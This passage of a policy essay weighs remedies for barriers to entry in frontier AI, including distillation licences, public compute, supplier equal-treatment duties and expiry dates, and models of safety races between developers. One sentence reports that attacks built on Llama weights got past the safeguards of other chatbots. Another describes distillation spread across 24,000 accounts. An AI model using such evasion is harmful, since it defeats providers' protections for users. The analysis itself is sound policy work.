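In two years, however, a developer that releases a major model every six months would release four before its first audit, and any of them could be much more dangerous than the last. The company can put off paperwork, fees and audits until it grows, but any model that fails the screening test has to be tested further without delay.

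### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise that a company or researcher who meets certain conditions will not be in breach of a rule. The EU's AI Act has one for open-source models, whose developers can skip some of the documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. That exception is reasonable because nobody can recall published weights.

Distillation rules could let researchers collect a limited number of outputs without penalty. The university laboratory that wants 50,000 worked examples would need about 100 million tokens, while the three Chinese companies in Anthropic's February report collected perhaps 32 billion. A limit of one billion tokens would separate them only if the provider verified who was behind each account and applied the limit to that person or organisation. The companies spread their requests over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 1.3 million tokens each,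 which is far fewer than the university would need.

Some safe harbours would help incumbents instead. If complying with a testing law protected developers from lawsuits, OpenAI would be protected, but a start-up exempt from the law could still be sued. Anthropic rejects this kind of immunity, even though the company would probably benefit from it.

### Licensed distillation

In 1909, Congress worried that one company would buy up the rights to popular songs for player pianos. So once a song's owner had allowed someone to copy it onto a piano roll, Congress let anyone else do so for a fixed fee of two cents a roll. Congress could similarly require AI providers to sell outputs for training at a published price.

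A licence to distil a leading model could be quite expensive and still help challengers. At ten times the usual rate, 32 billion tokens would cost $4.8 million, or 2.4% of the chip rental for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The leading companies would earn something from their discoveries, and the licence could forbid distilling hacking skills and require the buyer to test the finished model.

Nobody has tried this with frontier models, so there is no evidence about how well it would work. Someone would have to set the price, and the incumbents would have better information than the officials. A licence also assumes that the provider has property rights in its model's answers. Sokhansanj opposes giving developers such rights, partly because distillation helps to keep a few companies with the most compute and user data from dominating AI. If developers have no such rights, Congress could instead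 stop providers from enforcing their no-competition clauses against verified customers below a certain size.

### Public compute

The remedies so far reduce the cost of following rules. Governments can also try to reduce the cost of compute, which is the larger barrier for anyone who wants to train a frontier model.

In the United States, the main programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot has served about 900 research teams and educators since January 2024. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run NAIRR. OpenAI spends the yearly share, $7 million, on compute in about an hour and a quarter. The award pays mainly for staff, training and a website, while federal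 agencies and, according to NSF, more than 25 private partners provide the computing. If the centre spent the whole award on renting chips, it could rent only about 110 B300s.

NAIRR will therefore not produce a competitor to OpenAI. It may do more to ease the shortage of evaluators, because it trains people outside the large companies to work with advanced models, and one of its aims is to improve AI security.

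California's CalCompute is further behind. The law calls for "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", according to the text published by Counsel Stack, so the state would have to buy its own hardware. As of May 2026, the 14-member consortium meant to plan it could not form without money from the legislature, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which was campaigning for the funds.

In July 2026 the European Union invited companies to build up to seven AI "gigafactories". Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). Europe's largest public AI site has 25,000, according to Agence Europe. The EU and its members would promise to buy computing time at the new sites, which they would not own, and offer it to start-ups, researchers and public bodies.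 That promise should make it easier for the builders to raise money.

| | Four smaller sites | Three larger sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million | €4 billion |
| Matching money from member states | Same again | Same again | €5 billion |
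| Expected private investment | | | €20 billion |

The amounts for each site and the private investment come from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. Only the first €1 billion of EU money is firm. The rest depends on the next long-term EU budget, which the member states have not agreed on.

One of the larger sites could help a challenger considerably. With 100,000 B300s devoted to the job, it could complete a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's in about 109 days. But the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), so the operators will presumably sell much of their computing time to whoever pays most. Public buyers would supply about a third of the money and have many users to serve. A start-up is therefore more likely to get a few hundred chips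 than 100,000.

According to EuroHPC JU (2026), which runs the EU's public supercomputers, the EU also announced a competition in February to give one team up to 2.5% of their capacity for a year to train a frontier model. Officials have to choose between giving many companies a little help and giving one a lot, and only the second is likely to produce a frontier developer.

The gigafactories will also open late. In October the Commission moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December because it had received none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often bid at the last moment, so the lack of bids was only a weak sign that they weren't interested. The deadline for the smaller sites later moved again, to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to approve their contributions, as EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders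 for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains. The sites have up to 18 months to open after the contracts are signed, so some may not open until the second half of 2028.

If all seven were running at full size with B300s by the end of 2028, and the world's compute had kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would have about 0.5% of it. Newer chips might raise that to 1% or 2%. The EU has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure the hardware, so the programme will begin by buying a great deal from American companies, although it is meant to make Europe less dependent on them.

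### Equal treatment by suppliers

A challenger with the money for chips still has to get them from companies that may prefer its rivals. Google sells compute to other developers and competes with them. Amazon supplies compute to Anthropic, in which it has invested billions of dollars. A non-discrimination duty would require suppliers to charge every customer the same price for the same order and forbid them from refusing a customer because it competes with them or their partners. A similar duty on model providers would stop them from ignoring a university's breach of their terms while closing a start-up's account for the same thing.

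Equal-treatment rules can be hard to enforce. American railways gave secret discounts to large shippers such as Standard Oil, and Congress required equal treatment in 1887. The discounts continued, so Congress passed a stricter law in 1903. AI contracts would be even harder to police because they often combine chips, electricity, investment and a share of future revenue, which makes it difficult to tell what price anyone is paying.

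Even if the duty were perfectly enforced, large buyers would keep an advantage, because a start-up that orders 1,000 chips can't demand the price Microsoft gets for 500,000. The duty would help most against outright refusals to sell. It would need an exception for customers who fail a security check, which export control officials would have to accept and suppliers should not be able to use as an excuse to turn away other customers.

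### Expiry dates

A law that expires after three years unless Congress renews it should keep a useless barrier from lasting forever. Frazier recommends both expiry dates and a duty to collect data, since many state AI laws have neither and legislators cannot easily find out whether they work. The data matters at least as much as the expiry date, because a legislature that has not recorded how many would-be competitors gave up, or how many dangerous models the tests caught, will have little evidence for deciding whether to renew the law.

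An expiry date can also end a useful rule because Congress fails to renew it in time. American companies share information about hacking under an antitrust exemption. As of July 2026, it was due to expire on 30 September, and Congress was considering a longer extension. Sokhansanj wants to build on that exemption to help developers exchange evidence about distillation. Companies will be slow to set up a joint system if its legal basis might expire within months.

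Renewals also give lobbyists another chance to influence the rules, and incumbents have more lobbyists. Expiry dates suit chip controls and distillation limits best, because the benefit of these measures depends on the size and value of the American lead, which could both change completely in three years. The AI Overwatch Act's ban of at least 18 months is already close to this. The case for testing dangerous models will probably remain, so a compulsory review would be safer for testing rules than automatic expiry.

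### The case for having few frontier developers

All these remedies are based on the assumption that more challengers would be good. Some researchers think that having few frontier developers is itself a safety benefit. If they are right, removing barriers to entry could do harm.

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that some safety researchers think a few developers are easier to monitor than many. If every frontier developer needed six embedded evaluators, the number METR has at Anthropic, five developers would need 30 in total and fifty would need 300, which may be more than the number of suitable people.

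The other part is about racing. In a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, the company with the highest score wins the race and avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety. A company can raise its score by cutting safety, so its rivals cut theirs too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a certain number, companies keep racing even though they expect it to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026). She suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

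Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the problem. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable during a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can do machine learning engineering by itself and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower leaves more time to learn how to make the next models safe. A developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by at least

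Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term grows with N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger. The second grows because there are more rivals to beat. With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the sum is about 8.3% a month. A single rule for the whole industry would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.25%, because every developer slows down together and nobody loses the prize.

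| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, common rule limited to 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three developers, best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

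The 75% is an assumption Gan took from an AI Futures Project scenario, so the comparisons matter more than the probabilities themselves. If the starting probability is 25% instead, the best common rule lowers it to about 4%.

### Slowing the race without removing developers

The first three rows of Gan's table support the case for concentration, but the last two make that case a weaker argument for barriers to entry. Going from three developers to two lowers the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while a common rule that delays all three by no more than a year lowers it by 28. A government that can enforce such a rule on every developer would do better to keep all three than to remove one.

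The common rule has to bind everyone. If only one of the three slows down to the best common pace, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the probability falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that rivals will slow down in response to a credible promise. Either way, a limit on the pace of research is easier to enforce on five companies than on fifty, and even a limit that applies equally to all of them keeps the leader in front. Testing alone would not slow the race much. When Gan raised the share of compute that every racing developer spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the developers also spent more on capability research, and the probability fell only to 54%.

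Gan also finds that developers would slow down voluntarily if each published its discoveries at once, since none could get ahead. This would remove the barrier to entry as well as the race. But the result requires complete and immediate publication, and it leaves out foreign rivals, who would read everything. Criminals could read it too. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends a more modest version, sharing only safety research, as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

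These models treat developers as equals, whereas most barriers to entry leave a challenger behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. People in an experiment have far less to lose than a company, but the result suggests that a rule that slows a challenger without stopping it could make the challenger more reckless.

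High costs already keep the number of frontier developers small. Cheaper evaluations and fair access to chips might raise it from five to seven, but are very unlikely to raise it to fifty. Keeping out the two extra developers therefore avoids only the risk they would add to a race among five. In the main version of Gan's model, four or five developers already race as fast as they can, so adding more would not speed up the race. Total risk would still rise if each new developer added a separate danger.

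### Concentrated power and shared failures

Having fewer developers makes each of them harder to control. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, and customers who needed a frontier model could turn to OpenAI or Google. If hospitals, banks and the army all depended on one company, an official might hesitate to suspend its model even with good evidence of danger. Supervising Boeing was simple in one sense, because it was a single company, but the FAA depended on Boeing's own employees to do much of the work. A company that controlled the most capable AI could have more influence over the government than Boeing did, and voters would have few ways to correct that.

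Concentration also makes each failure larger. Suppose each model has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If three models serve all the banks equally, a fault in one disables a third of the banks. With ten models, it disables a tenth. The average number of banks disabled per year is the same, but the financial system can probably survive losing a tenth of its banks for a day much more easily than losing a third.

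That benefit disappears if the ten models share the same faults. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* reports that researchers used Meta's published Llama weights to develop attacks that also got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude. Ten developers who distil the same model may be little safer than one. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, also find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as companies' technologies become more alike. This is a better safety argument against widespread imitation than most that the developers have made, but it applies equally to a market with three similar incumbents.

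Legislators who still want fewer frontier developers could limit the number openly, by issuing a few licences to companies with good safety records. Paperwork, scarce evaluators and unequal access to chips also reduce the number, but the companies that remain are the ones with the most money.
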